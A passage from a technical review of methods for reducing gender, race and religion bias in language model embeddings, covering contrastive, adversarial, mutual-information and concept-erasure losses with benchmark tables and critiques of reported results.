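| Without the masked-word loss | 55.8 | 51.1 | 0.97 |
| Without the contrastive term | 84.9 | 57.2 | 0.86 |
| Without the alignment term | 85.0 | 57.3 | 0.88 |

Without the masked-word loss, the encoder still did well on inference, but BERT's output layer could no longer use its hidden states, as with FairFil. Removing either of the other two loss terms raised SS by only about one point, so neither accounts for most of the improvement. The masked-word loss may explain part of it, because training on gender-balanced text is a form of counterfactual data augmentation. MABEL also has an advantage on the inference tests because it was trained on inference data.

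LMS fell to 76.9 when He et al. replaced the entailments with contradictory sentences, and to 78.4 when they instead encoded the same sentence twice under different dropout. SS stayed between 55.7 and 58.9 with every kind of pair, so the choice of pairs affected language ability more than the stereotype score.

### Separating stereotypes from other sentences

In *Compensatory Debiasing For Gender Imbalances In Language Models*, Woo, Nam and colleagues (2023) introduce GuiDebias, a method that uses two collections of sentences. For stereotype sentences, the loss reduces the angle and distance between the representations of the two gender groups. For non-stereotype sentences, a preservation term keeps the model's representations consistent with the original model's. This addresses a weakness of earlier penalties, which applied to "nurse" or "she" in every context, but it requires someone to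 sort the sentences first.

Woo and colleagues' code repository, *Official scripts for "Compensatory Debiasing for Gender Imbalances in Language Models"*, lists an SS of 55.36 and an LMS of 83.83 for gender in BERT. The average SEAT effect size fell from 0.620 to 0.196, and the GLUE average rose slightly, from 75.6 to 76.5. Galea and Borg (2025), in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, retrained English BERT on Woo and colleagues' data and got a much smaller improvement on SEAT, to 0.543. CrowS-Pairs improved clearly, from 60.5 to 53.1. (The method did not transfer well to Maltese.)

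### Amplifying the bias first

*Prompt Tuning Pushes Farther, Contrastive Learning Pulls Closer* addresses the problem that counterfactual pairs are too easy. Its method, CCPA, makes the pairs harder before training on them.

In the first stage, BERT stays frozen. A small network produces a prompt made of vectors, like *ADEPT*'s, and the prompt is placed before both sentences of a pair. Training adjusts this network to lower the cosine similarity between the two sentences, so the prompt brings out whatever BERT represents differently for men and women. A second term keeps the sentence vectors from moving into regions where real sentences never fall. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance along each direction relative to how much the original vectors vary in that direction.

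In the second stage, training adjusts BERT while the prompt stays fixed. The InfoNCE loss, used alongside the masked-word loss, now pulls the separated pairs back together. Auto-Debias follows the same two steps, but its prompts are made of words.

CCPA needed only 10,510 sentences. BERT's average SEAT effect size fell from 0.621 to 0.249 and its SS from 60.28 to 56.61, while LMS hardly changed, at 84.44. Leaving out the first stage shows what the amplification contributed:

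| Version of CCPA | SEAT | CrowS-Pairs | SS | LMS | ICAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 0.249 | 51.6 | 56.6 | 84.4 | 73.3 |
| No prompt | 0.347 | 60.4 | 54.8 | 81.3 | 73.5 |
| No prompt or masked-word loss | 0.424 | 34.6 | 54.0 | 61.9 | 56.9 |

Amplifying the bias helped on SEAT and CrowS-Pairs but not on StereoSet, where SS was closer to 50 without it and ICAT was about the same. A prompt of nine vectors did better than the standard three on the stereotype measures, with a SEAT effect size of 0.174 and an SS of 54.8, but LMS fell to 82.6.

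### Triplets in place of pairs

In *TriCon-Fair* (November 2025), Lyu, Li and colleagues change the formula. They argue that InfoNCE ties the pull and the push together, which Yeh, Hong and colleagues had identified in image models (*Decoupled Contrastive Learning*, 2021). In InfoNCE's gradient, the same factor multiplies both forces: 1 minus the fraction in the formula, or 0.02 in the basketball example. Both forces therefore almost vanish when the right partner is easy to identify.

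Yeh and colleagues removed the right partner from the sum in the denominator, which keeps the pull at full strength. With batches of 256 images, accuracy on a standard recognition test rose from 61.8 to 65.9 per cent. The coupling Yeh and colleagues describe is between similar and dissimilar examples, not between social groups, but Lyu and colleagues say that because of it, "improvements for one group inadvertently compromise the other".

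TriCon-Fair trains on triplets built from CrowS-Pairs:

- The anchor is the more stereotypical sentence of a pair, such as the one about the female astrophysicist.
- The positive is the other sentence of the pair, here about a male astrophysicist.
- The negative is a new sentence that reinforces the stereotype but changes something central, such as the profession. A frozen language model writes it. If that fails, the method takes a sentence from another category of bias.

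Filters then remove triplets that are toxic or whose anchor and positive differ too much in meaning. Let s₊ be the cosine similarity of the anchor with the positive and s₋ its similarity with the negative. The loss is

L = −log σ((s₊ − 0.5)/0.05) − β log(1 − σ((s₋ − 0.2)/0.05))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and β weights the push. The first part approaches zero once s₊ is well above 0.5, and the second once s₋ is well below 0.2. The full loss adds the model's ordinary language modelling loss with a weight of 1.

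The pull and the push no longer share a factor, but the pull still weakens when the pair is already close. At s₊ = 0.9, the first part of the loss is 0.0003, and its slope is 0.007, compared with 0.2 for InfoNCE in the earlier example. If s₋ is 0.8 and β is 1, the second part is 12. Training would then almost entirely push apart two stereotyped sentences about the same group. This could weaken the stereotype, but it could equally weaken anything else the sentences share.

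The positives also have problems. In CrowS-Pairs they are only less stereotypical, although Lyu and colleagues call them unbiased. One sentence says that people who live in trailer parks are alcoholics, and its partner says the same of people who live in mansions. Pulling these together trains the model to treat the two insults alike. Another pair replaces "mentally ill people" with "White people", although the two groups overlap.

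### How well TriCon-Fair works

Lyu and colleagues tested two encoders and two generative models on StereoSet. Each cell gives the original model's score, then the score with TriCon-Fair:

| Model | Gender SS | Race SS | Religion SS | LMS | ICAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 60.28 → 55.68 | 57.03 → 56.82 | 59.70 → 57.13 | 84.17 → 82.89 | 69.02 → 72.05 |
| ALBERT | 59.93 → 56.33 | 57.51 → 55.42 | 60.32 → 56.58 | 89.77 → 86.71 | 73.16 → 76.11 |
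| GPT-2 | 62.65 → 55.43 | 58.90 → 57.33 | 63.26 → 58.31 | 91.01 → 90.58 | 69.90 → 77.86 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 56.25 → 52.53 | 43.36 → 45.47 | – → 56.12 | – → 92.48 | – → 89.95 |

Every stereotype score that had a baseline for comparison moved towards 50, though BERT's score for race barely changed. GPT-2 improved most, and its language modelling score (LMS) hardly fell. Accuracy on inference and sentiment tasks stayed within half a point of the original for BERT and GPT-2, while ALBERT lost 1.2 points on sentiment.

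Llama 2's ICAT of 89.95 is inflated because Lyu and colleagues average the three stereotype scores before computing it. A score below 50 for race therefore offsets scores above 50 for gender and religion. Computing ICAT for each category and then averaging gives about 84.4.

The same averaging affects the comparison with MABEL, which has a higher ICAT on BERT (73.07 against TriCon-Fair's 72.05). MABEL's figure covers only gender. On gender alone, TriCon-Fair's scores give an ICAT of about 73.5, slightly above MABEL's but below the 74.84 listed for GuiDebias, which Lyu and colleagues left out of their comparison. On BERT, TriCon-Fair scores about the same as methods that are two or three years older.

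Even these small differences are uncertain, because Lyu and colleagues took the baseline figures from earlier papers instead of rerunning the methods. Their FairFil figures, for example, come from He and colleagues' version. They also trained TriCon-Fair on CrowS-Pairs, which Nangia and colleagues had collected only as test data, so CrowS-Pairs cannot be used to test it. This training may also give TriCon-Fair an advantage on StereoSet, because American crowdworkers wrote sentences about many of the same stereotypes for both datasets.

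Lyu and colleagues also tested parts of the loss on BERT. Without the language modelling loss, LMS fell to 80.10, while the gender SS was about the same, at 55.50. Replacing the triplet loss with a pairwise contrastive loss raised SS to 57.12. They report the full model's LMS as 84.17 in this experiment but 82.89 in their main results. The higher figure matches the original BERT's, and the ICAT reported beside it, 72.30, is inconsistent with both LMS values. Removing the language modelling loss therefore lowered LMS by either 2.8 or 4.1 points.

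### What the pull erases

If the loss pulls a "he" sentence and its "she" version completely together, they have the same vector, and no classifier that uses only that vector can tell them apart. That is the aim for a sentence about a doctor's research, but swapping words can also change a sentence's meaning. CCPA's list of ten word pairs contains no names except John and Mary, so the swap turns "Anna told Tom that she was late" into "Anna told Tom that he was late". The loss then pulls these two sentences together, even though a different person is late in each. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) warn that simple swaps ignore social context and can harm language modelling. They add context to the swapped text so that it more closely resembles the pre-training data.

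The masked-word loss helps to preserve information about gender. The contrastive loss acts on the vector for the whole sentence, while predicting a hidden "her" requires the vectors of individual tokens to retain the gender of "she". After fine-tuning on ordinary coreference resolution, which depends on such information, MABEL scored 73.5, the same as BERT, and FairFil scored 71.8. MABEL's contrastive term also helps to preserve gender, as the guitar example showed.

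Some researchers nevertheless treat closeness between male and female words as a sign of success. He et al. plotted sentence vectors for words such as "man" and "woman" and considered it an improvement that MABEL had moved them closer together. *Bridging the Fairness Gap* (2025) likewise takes the distance between male and female words under Auto-Debias as evidence that bias persists. By that standard, "mother" and "father" should end up with the same vector. A stereotype is better measured by whether "nurse" is closer to one than to the other, and "nurse" can be equally close to both even when the two are far apart.

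Newer work chooses more carefully which texts to treat as equivalent. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) labels about 2,500 pairs of prompts by whether the person's demographic group should affect a correct answer, and equalises a model's training rewards across pairs where it should not. *Acmite* (2026) pairs the stereotype that women lack technical competence with a statement that defines competence by individual skill. Both statements refer to women, so the pair differs in the generalisation but not in the gender.

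## Can training make gender unrecoverable from the embeddings?

A contrastive loss makes the vectors of a "he" sentence and its "she" version similar, but a classifier may still be able to tell them apart. Adversarial training adds such a classifier to training. While the encoder learns a task, a second network, the adversary, learns to predict the protected attribute from the encoder's vectors. The encoder's loss falls when the adversary's predictions get worse.

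### An adversary in the loss

Write h(x) for the encoder's vector for a text x, y for the correct answer to the task, and a for the attribute, here gender. The task classifier c and the adversary adv both read h(x). With L as the cross-entropy, the negative log probability of the right answer, the whole procedure is

min over h, c and max over adv of: L(c(h(x)), y) − λ L(adv(h(x)), a)

The adversary maximises this expression by lowering its own loss, and the encoder minimises it partly by raising the adversary's loss. In practice, developers insert a gradient-reversal layer between the two networks. This layer passes the vector to the adversary unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by −λ during backpropagation. So if a larger value in some coordinate would lower the adversary's loss, training adjusts the encoder's parameters to make that value smaller.

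When men and women are equally common, an adversary that can only guess gives each a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of 0.69. Suppose instead that one coordinate is +1 for women and −1 for men, and the adversary has learned to read it. If a training step swaps the signs, the adversary becomes confidently wrong. If it gives the right answer a probability of 0.01, its loss is 4.6. Because the encoder is trained to increase this loss, it is rewarded more for swapping the signs than for removing gender. Any classifier that learns the new signs can still identify everyone's gender from the vector.

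### What a new classifier still finds

Elazar and Goldberg (2018) checked for such leftovers in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained a small recurrent network, which reads a tweet word by word, as an encoder to predict either the tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. The attributes to be removed were the tweet author's race, gender and age, each divided into two equally large groups. The race labels came from a model that used the author's location and wording, so they mostly reflect dialect. After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary on the encoder's vectors for the same tweets.

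| Task | Attribute | Recovered, no adversary | Recovered, with adversary | Task accuracy, no adversary | Task accuracy, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 67.4 | 64.7 |
| Mention | race | 71.5 | 63.1 | 81.2 | 81.5 |
| Mention | gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 77.5 | 75.6 |
| Mention | age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 74.7 | 72.5 |

(All figures are percentages, and guessing would recover 50.)

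In the first row, the adversary's accuracy at predicting race had fallen to 49.0 per cent, so race appeared to be gone during training. But the new classifier predicted race with 56.0 per cent accuracy, and with 59.7 per cent on tweets that the encoder had never seen. The adversary reduced the recovery of gender by only 1.6 points.

Stronger adversaries helped somewhat. Using five adversaries at once reduced recovery of race in the sentiment task to 54.8 per cent, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn the task. Raising λ to 5 also left sentiment accuracy at chance. No setting worked best for every attribute, and none removed the information completely.

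Elazar and Goldberg ruled out overfitting as the cause of the leak, because new classifiers also recovered the attributes from the encoder's own training tweets, with 58 to 64 per cent accuracy. They then combined parts of a leaky encoder and a well-guarded one. Accuracy was 59.3 per cent with leaky word vectors and a guarded recurrent layer, and 67.8 per cent with guarded word vectors and a leaky recurrent layer, so most of the leak came from the recurrent layer, which combines the words. Rare words also contributed, probably because a word typical of one group can appear too few times for training to correct its vector.

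### Minimising mutual information

Another approach is to penalise the information itself rather than one classifier's success at reading it. The mutual information between a vector V and an attribute A is

I(V; A) = H(A) − H(A | V)

H(A) is the uncertainty about the attribute before seeing the vector, which is 0.69 nats for two equally common genders. H(A | V) is the uncertainty after seeing it. If an ideal classifier is always 90 per cent sure after seeing the vector, 0.33 nats of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is 0.37 nats. If the mutual information is zero, no classifier can do better than guessing.

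A training procedure cannot compute H(A | V) directly. It would need the true probability of each gender at every possible vector, while the data contain a limited number of vectors that rarely repeat. It has to approximate those probabilities with a classifier q, whose cross-entropy has two parts:

CE(q) = H(A | V) + KL(p ‖ q)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ q) measures how far q's probabilities are from the true ones, p, and is never negative. Adversarial training raises CE(q), but swapping the signs in the earlier example raises it only by raising the divergence. H(A) − CE(q) is a lower bound on the mutual information, so lowering it need not lower the mutual information itself.

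Colombo, Clavel and Piantanida (2021), in *A Novel Estimator of Mutual Information for Learning to Disentangle Textual Representations*, restore the missing divergence term. Their penalty is essentially H(A) − CE(q) + KL(p ‖ q), added to the task loss with a weight λ. They estimate the divergence with another classifier, trained to distinguish real pairs of vector and attribute from pairs whose attribute comes from q. Another version replaces KL with a Rényi divergence, which is never smaller. Both versions are upper bounds in theory, but Colombo and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is no longer strict when a trained classifier estimates the divergence.

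On Elazar and Goldberg's tweets, again with a recurrent encoder, a new classifier did no better than chance at predicting the author's race, and task accuracy fell by about 5 per cent. The adversarial loss broke down when λ exceeded 5. An earlier upper bound, used in *Improving Disentangled Text Representation Learning with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2020), was hard to control. It either left race recoverable with about 60 per cent accuracy or removed nearly everything useful for the task. When the attribute was restaurant category, which had five values instead of two, the adversarial loss failed even at λ = 0.01.

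Wang, Cheng and Henao (2023), in *Toward Fairness in Text Generation via Mutual Information Minimization*, brought this kind of loss to GPT-2. They trained an extra layer on top of the frozen model to reduce the mutual information between its hidden states and the gender that a sentence mentions most. Ideally, the estimate would use sentences that the model itself generates. But generation is slow, the model changes at every step, and by an earlier estimate only 6.75 per cent of GPT-2's sentences about occupations lean towards one gender. Wang and colleagues therefore used ordinary text and weighted each sentence by

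P_debiased(sentence) / P_original(sentence)

If the debiased model assigns a sentence twice the probability that the original model does, the sentence gets a weight of 2. The weights are then rescaled to add up to one. This technique is called importance sampling.

With the fairness loss alone, the model tended to write sentences such as "She is known for his way of being a doctor", which balance the genders by mixing pronouns but are ungrammatical. Wang and colleagues added a term that preserves GPT-2's probabilities for gendered words once the text has mentioned a gender, and they also trained the model to predict the next word in neutral sentences. They then had the model complete prompts about 18 occupations and divided the number of completions about the rarer gender by the number about the more common one. This ratio averaged 0.421 for GPT-2 and 0.837 for the debiased model, while perplexity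 rose from 29.4 to 31.4. Importance sampling contributed little, since the ratio was 0.824 without it.

### Gender in a word's neighbours

An attribute can also remain recoverable from the relations between vectors. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed this for the two methods of debiasing static embeddings, GN-GloVe and Bolukbasi and colleagues' projection. After the projection, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

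Projecting out the gender component hardly changes such similarities. If two vectors of length 1 have gender components u_g and w_g, the projection lowers their dot product by u_g × w_g. Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have a similarity of 0.60 and each has a gender component of 0.3. The dot product falls to 0.51, and rescaling both vectors to length 1 brings the similarity back up to 0.56.

Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that leaned most towards women in the original vectors and the 500 that leaned most towards men, leaving out words such as "mother". They split the debiased vectors for these words into two clusters with k-means, which groups nearby points without using labels, and checked how well the clusters matched the original leanings. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 such words and tested it on another 4,000.

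In *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas (2019) repeated both tests on ELMo without debiasing it. They drew one random sentence per word and averaged the results over ten draws.

| Vectors | Clusters match gender (%) | Classifier accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec, original | 99.9 | 98.3 |
| word2vec, after projection | 92.5 | 88.9 |
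| GloVe, original | 100 | 98.7 |
| GN-GloVe | 85.6 | 96.5 |
| ELMo, original | 70.1 | 85.6 |

(Basta and colleagues attribute the 88.9 to the original word2vec vectors and the 98.3 to the debiased ones, which is the wrong way round.)

The results for static embeddings overstate how much stereotype remains. The most gendered words include "breastfeeding" and "bra" on the female side and "teammates" and "training camp" on the male side, so clusters based on topic alone would also match the gender labels. But the pattern also holds for occupations. In word2vec, the correlation between an occupation's original gender leaning and its number of male-leaning neighbours fell only from 0.747 to 0.606 after projection.

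A weak result in the clustering test is poor evidence that gender is gone from the embeddings. ELMo looks much less gendered in that test than in the classifier test. Its vectors also vary with the sentence, so the clustering may separate them mainly by context, while a trained classifier can still detect gender from smaller differences. ELMo was more gendered than the static vectors in the neighbour test, with an average correlation of 0.89.

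### What linear erasure guarantees

*LEACE* proves that every linear probe can only guess once both groups have the same average vector, whereas the results so far depend on which classifier the researchers trained. A linear probe's output for a vector v is b + w·v, so its average output for a group depends only on the group's average vector. If women and men have the same average vector, the probe's average output is therefore the same for both. With a convex loss, such as cross-entropy, the average loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average output (Jensen's inequality). The probe therefore can't have a lower average loss than one that gives everyone that average output.

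The edit that makes the averages equal has a closed form, so it needs no adversary and no gradient steps:

r(v) = v − W⁺PW(v − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors. W rescales them to vary equally in every direction, P keeps only what correlates with gender, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For an attribute with two values, the edit removes at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes, whereas INLP can remove hundreds.

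Gender can still be recoverable when both groups have the same average embedding. Suppose one coordinate is 0 for every man, 1 for three-quarters of women and −3 for the other quarter. Both groups average 0, so the guarantee holds, but a network can identify everyone's gender by checking whether the coordinate is zero. Even a linear score carries some information, because it ranks a randomly chosen woman above a randomly chosen man 75 per cent of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that the guarantee does not cover AUROC, which measures this kind of ranking.

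On the short biographies that Ravfogel and colleagues used, the *LEACE* edit lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting professions from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. The typical gap between men and women in correct predictions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the profession classifier on the edited vectors raised its accuracy to 78.1 per cent but widened the gap to 0.158, which undid about two-thirds of the reduction.

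One possible reason is that the gap compares men and women within a profession, while the edit equalises averages over everyone. If a coordinate is higher for women among nurses and equally higher for men among surgeons, the overall averages can match, and the edit does not change the coordinate. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes equal averages over everyone from equal averages within each class of the task.

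### Classifiers that are not linear

*LEACE* conjectures that nobody can block all nonlinear classifiers without damaging the vectors unless they know in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the vectors could contain gender in encrypted form. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still called the problem "largely" open.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) measured how much information about gender and race earlier methods leave in BERT. Even after the best of these methods, nonlinear classifiers identified gender or race 8 to 14 percentage points more often than always guessing the larger group would. The gap was widest, at 14 points, for gender in the biographies with a fine-tuned encoder. The comparison included an adversarial method that retrains the encoder, so Elazar and Goldberg's warning applies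 to transformers as well.

Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, trains a series of small networks on top of the encoder's vectors. Its penalty is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is large when people with similar vectors tend to share a gender. With a suitable measure of similarity, HSIC is zero only if the vector and gender are independent. Obliviator brought the nonlinear classifiers' accuracy at predicting gender close to chance, but it also removed information about professions.

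Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reduced that cost with a different preservation term. A network e turns the vector v into an erased version, and a second network d has to rebuild v from the erased version and the gender label a:

loss = ‖v − d(e(v), a)‖² + λ HSIC(e(v), a)

Because d receives gender separately, e(v) can drop it without making the reconstruction worse. The table gives approximate accuracies on the biographies, and those for Obliviator are at a similar level of erasure.

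| Model | Gender recovered (%) | Profession, Simai and colleagues (%) | Profession, Obliviator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56 | 74 | 56–61 |
| GPT-2 | 58 | 70 | 56–65 |
| DeepSeek (7 billion parameters) | 57 | 76 | 50–70 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 63 | 81 | 66–74 |

For BERT, 56 per cent is roughly chance. Simai and colleagues also prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and e(v) is independent of gender, then e(v) keeps everything except gender. Training on a finite dataset may not meet either condition. The proof also assumes that everything else in the vector is independent of gender, which is rarely true of information about people's careers.

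### Is unrecoverability the right aim?

If nine in ten nurses are women, any vector that identifies someone as a nurse also indicates that the person is probably a woman. No method could then make gender completely unrecoverable without making nurses harder to recognise. Simai and colleagues accept this limit and write that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee". A model that writes or interprets text also needs gender information for ordinary grammar, as GPT-2's mixed pronouns showed.

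A model may also encode gender without using it, although completely erasing the information would prevent any use. When the *LEACE* experiments removed part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time, its word predictions suffered most at layer 11, even though linear probes identified parts of speech best in earlier layers. How easily a probe identifies parts of speech is therefore a poor guide to where the model relies on them, and the same may be true of gender.

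The case for erasing gender depends on how people use an encoder after its release. Gonen and Goldberg give the example of a classifier that learns from biased hiring records to prefer men's CVs. Even without gender labels, it can pick up gender from words whose embeddings kept their old neighbours. The refitted profession classifier shows how easily this can happen, and Orgad and colleagues found in 2022 that the ease of extracting gender indicates bias in applications better than association tests do. Elazar and Goldberg call their aim "fairness by blindness", and prove that on balanced data a classifier blind to an attribute also satisfies the usual statistical definitions of fairness.

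Making gender unrecoverable therefore suits a system with one fixed purpose that never requires gender, such as a program that shortlists job applicants. The developer can erase gender from only that program's input. A general encoder should not be treated this way, because applications such as coreference resolution need gender.

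## Can these losses handle several biases at once, or other languages?

Most of the losses so far correct one bias, in English, using handwritten word lists. Correcting a second bias requires new lists and often a second training run. EAR, the penalty on narrow attention, doesn't need word lists.

### What pairs of words leave out

Word pairs suit a bias between two groups that each have their own words, which is only partly true of gender. A non-binary person's pronoun may be "they", which in most texts refers to several people, so a penalty that made "they" as likely as "he" everywhere would damage ordinary grammar. Gandhi and colleagues treat gender as binary and concede that this erases non-binary people.

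These losses are less suited to race, because few words define a racial group and researchers often use first names instead. In *A Robust Bias Mitigation Procedure Based on the Stereotype Content Model*, Ungless, Rafferty and colleagues (2022) found that some names, such as "Leroy", in a published test of bias against Black Americans do not belong mainly to Black people.

Separate corrections can also miss a bias against people who belong to two groups at once. Suppose a model gives "lawyer" a probability of 0.3 after a phrase about a white man or a Black woman, and 0.1 after a phrase about a Black man or a white woman. The average is 0.2 for men, women, Black people and white people, so a gender penalty and a race penalty computed from these averages would both be zero.

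Comparing more than two groups is easier. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, use the same divergence as Auto-Debias, in a form that takes any number of groups:

L = (1/n) Σ_i KL(p_i ‖ p̄)

Here p_i is the model's distribution over the next word when the sentence mentions group i, and p̄ is the average of the n distributions. Suppose the model completes "works as" with "engineer" at probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 for three nationalities, and with "cleaner" otherwise. The average probability is 0.5 for each job, the three divergences are 0.193, 0 and 0.193, and the loss is 0.129.

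The HEIMAT method also replaces most of the hand-made lists. It prompts the model for the people it associates with a situation, prompts it again for related groups, and builds sentences that differ only in the group. A researcher still has to name the type of bias and supply the prompt templates. BERT's StereoSet stereotype score (SS) fell from 60.3 to 52.7 for gender and from 57.0 to 53.7 for race, while its GLUE average barely changed.

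### Warmth and competence in place of stereotype lists

Ungless and colleagues used social psychology to find an alternative to stereotype lists. According to the stereotype content model, people judge other groups mainly by warmth and competence, and see disfavoured groups as cold, incompetent or both. If so, four short word lists, for warmth, coldness, competence and incompetence, could replace a separate stereotype list for every group.

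They kept Kaneko and Bollegala's loss but changed the words it uses and summed the debiasing term over both dimensions. The target words are now people's names, of which 20 are African American, 20 are European American and 10 are common among Mexican American women. The attribute words are the 32 most frequent words from each of the four lists. The sentences came from Reddit because African American names rarely appeared in the news corpus that Kaneko and Bollegala had used.

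The bias test, which is related to SEAT, places words in real Reddit sentences and combines the effect sizes from many samples. The training data excluded the African American and European American names used in this test.

| Association | BERT before | BERT after |
|---|---|---|
| White names with warmth, Black names with coldness | 0.77 | −0.12 |
| White names with competence, Black names with incompetence | 0.67 | −0.18 |
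| White names with pleasant words, Black names with unpleasant ones | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| White men's names with warmth, Mexican American women's with coldness | 0.43 | −0.03 |
| White men's names with competence, Mexican American women's with incompetence | 0.51 | −0.04 |
| White men's and Mexican American women's names with stereotypes specific to each | 0.50 | 0.08 |

The last row is the most encouraging because the specific stereotypes (such as "feisty" for Mexican American women) were not in the training lists. Correcting the two general dimensions seems to have also weakened these stereotypes.

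However, like the original, the loss has the flaw of penalising whatever a name shares with all the attribute words. Ungless and colleagues do not report a control with random words. They also note that because they both trained and tested on Reddit, it is unclear how well the correction works on other text.

The method still needs names or other words for each group, and its two dimensions, warmth and competence, do not cover every stereotype. To save work, Ungless and colleagues always assume that the model represents the more marginalised group as cold and incompetent. They acknowledge that people in Western countries do not strongly associate men or women with coldness, and that the theory may miss stereotypes about immigrants.

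### Training on the worst group

Gandhi and colleagues' RobustDebias uses no word lists. It changes how training combines the losses of different sentences. Ordinary training minimises their average. Distributionally robust optimisation instead minimises the loss on whichever group of sentences the model predicts worst:

min over θ of max over g of (average loss in group g)

where θ stands for the model's parameters. The doctor example, in which ordinary training gives "his" a probability p of 0.8, shows why this could reduce bias. Treat the "his" sentences as one group and the "her" sentences as another. Their losses are −log p and −log(1 − p), which at p = 0.8 are 0.22 and 1.61. The larger of the two is smallest at p = 0.5, where both are 0.69. The rarer pronoun no longer counts for less.

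RobustDebias does not form its groups this way. It trains on HolisticBias, a collection of template sentences that combine nouns for people with several hundred descriptions of them, and masks the noun. An autoencoder, a small network that learns to compress BERT's vectors and rebuild them, sorts the sentences into six groups. It gives more weight to sentences about the rarer types of bias, so every sentence needs a label such as "gender" or "religion". The loss then uses only the six hardest sentences in each group. (In the formula that Gandhi and colleagues adopt, only the worst group counts, but they describe RobustDebias as averaging over the groups.)

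The table gives StereoSet results for BERT after training on 157,076 sentences about gender, race and religion.

| Training | LMS | SS | ICAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average loss | 83.78 | 59.15 | 68.44 |
| Hardest sentences in the batch, no groups | 83.32 | 65.91 | 56.81 |
| Hardest sentences in the worst group, grouped by type of bias | 87.88 | 55.65 | 77.94 |
| Groups from an autoencoder without labels | 85.75 | 53.32 | 80.05 |
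| RobustDebias | 85.35 | 52.25 | 81.51 |

RobustDebias brought BERT's SS 6.9 points closer to 50 than ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did, without harming language modelling. One model covers all three biases. SS also improved for RoBERTa, from 65.13 to 54.91, and for ALBERT, from 62.35 to 55.92. The autoencoder without labels achieved 5.8 of BERT's 6.9 points, so a developer could leave out the labels and lose little of the improvement.

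It is less clear why the method works. It groups sentences by topics such as gender, race and religion, but fairness depends on how the model treats different people within a topic. If 80 per cent of the sentences in every topic favour "his", then p = 0.8 is still the best value for each topic, and equalising the topics changes nothing. Picking the hardest sentences could help, because a sentence with "her" is harder for a model that expects "his". But a batch of 32 sentences split into six groups has only about five per group, so picking the six hardest will often select the whole group. When Gandhi and colleagues selected hard sentences without using groups, BERT became more stereotyped.

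The results are also hard to trust in detail. Gandhi and colleagues write in one place that they fine-tuned each model once, and in another that the figures average five random seeds. They don't report how much results vary between runs. They also tested two larger datasets that add three types of bias. On the smaller one, every training method's SS for BERT is 1.04 times its SS on the original dataset, and every LMS is 1.03 times as high, with the ratios constant almost to the last decimal place. Separate training runs would not normally differ by a constant factor, so these figures add no independent support.

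### What happens to the other biases

Correcting one bias can change others. Chand and colleagues applied four methods to ten models, targeting gender, race, religion or profession each time, and measured all four biases after each of the 160 interventions. ICAT, a score that combines language modelling with the absence of stereotypes, improved significantly on the targeted bias in 20.6 per cent of interventions. It got significantly worse in 31.5 per cent of the 480 measurements on the other biases.

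Of the four methods behind these percentages, only BiasEdit trains with a loss, while the others steer the model with a prompt or a projection. BiasEdit lowered SS on the targeted bias in 72.5 per cent of its runs, compared with 35 to 45 per cent for the others, although Chand and colleagues count any fall as a success, even one that takes the score further below 50. Its effects also varied most from model to model. The 31.5 per cent covers all four methods, so it does not show how often BiasEdit does harm. Religion seemed especially sensitive to corrections aimed at other biases, but its test had only 78 items, so one changed answer moves the score by 1.3 points.

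Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasEdit*, designed the method to handle several biases together. The language model stays frozen while a small "editor" network learns to change a few of its layers. The editor receives the gradient of the debiasing term and outputs a change to the weights. Its loss is

L = KL(P(s) ‖ P(a)) + KL(P(a) ‖ P(s)) + λ KL(P₀(m) ‖ P(m))

where s, a and m are the stereotypical, anti-stereotypical and meaningless versions of a StereoSet sentence, P is the edited model and P₀ the original. The first two terms make the stereotype and its opposite equally likely, and the last preserves the probability of the meaningless sentence.

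Xu and colleagues trained one editor on gender, race and religion together. In Llama 3 8B, SS fell from 72.3 to 49.2 for gender, from 65.0 to 53.5 for race and from 60.9 to 51.1 for religion, while LMS dropped by 10 to 13 points. In GPT-2, LMS fell by 2 to 9 points with the preservation term and by 52 to 62 points without it.

These scores overstate how well the editor works, because in the evaluation it computes its changes from batches of the test sentences. In a harder test that replaces the key words with synonyms, editing improved Llama 3's gender score from 45.4 to 49.2 but moved Mistral's from 48.2 to 58.2, further from the ideal of 50. The synonyms alone had lowered the unedited Llama 3's score from 72.3 to 45.4, so its StereoSet score depends heavily on the exact choice of words.

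Chand and colleagues trained BiasEdit on one bias at a time, so they did not test the joint version. Lan and colleagues trained HEIMAT on gender and race only, then tested it on all nine categories of CrowS-Pairs, so their results show directly how the loss affects biases it was not trained on. The table shows scores for six of the categories, where 50 is ideal, for English BERT and for CamemBERT, a French encoder.

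| Category | BERT before | BERT after | CamemBERT before | CamemBERT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (trained) | 58.0 | 50.0 | 57.0 | 52.3 |
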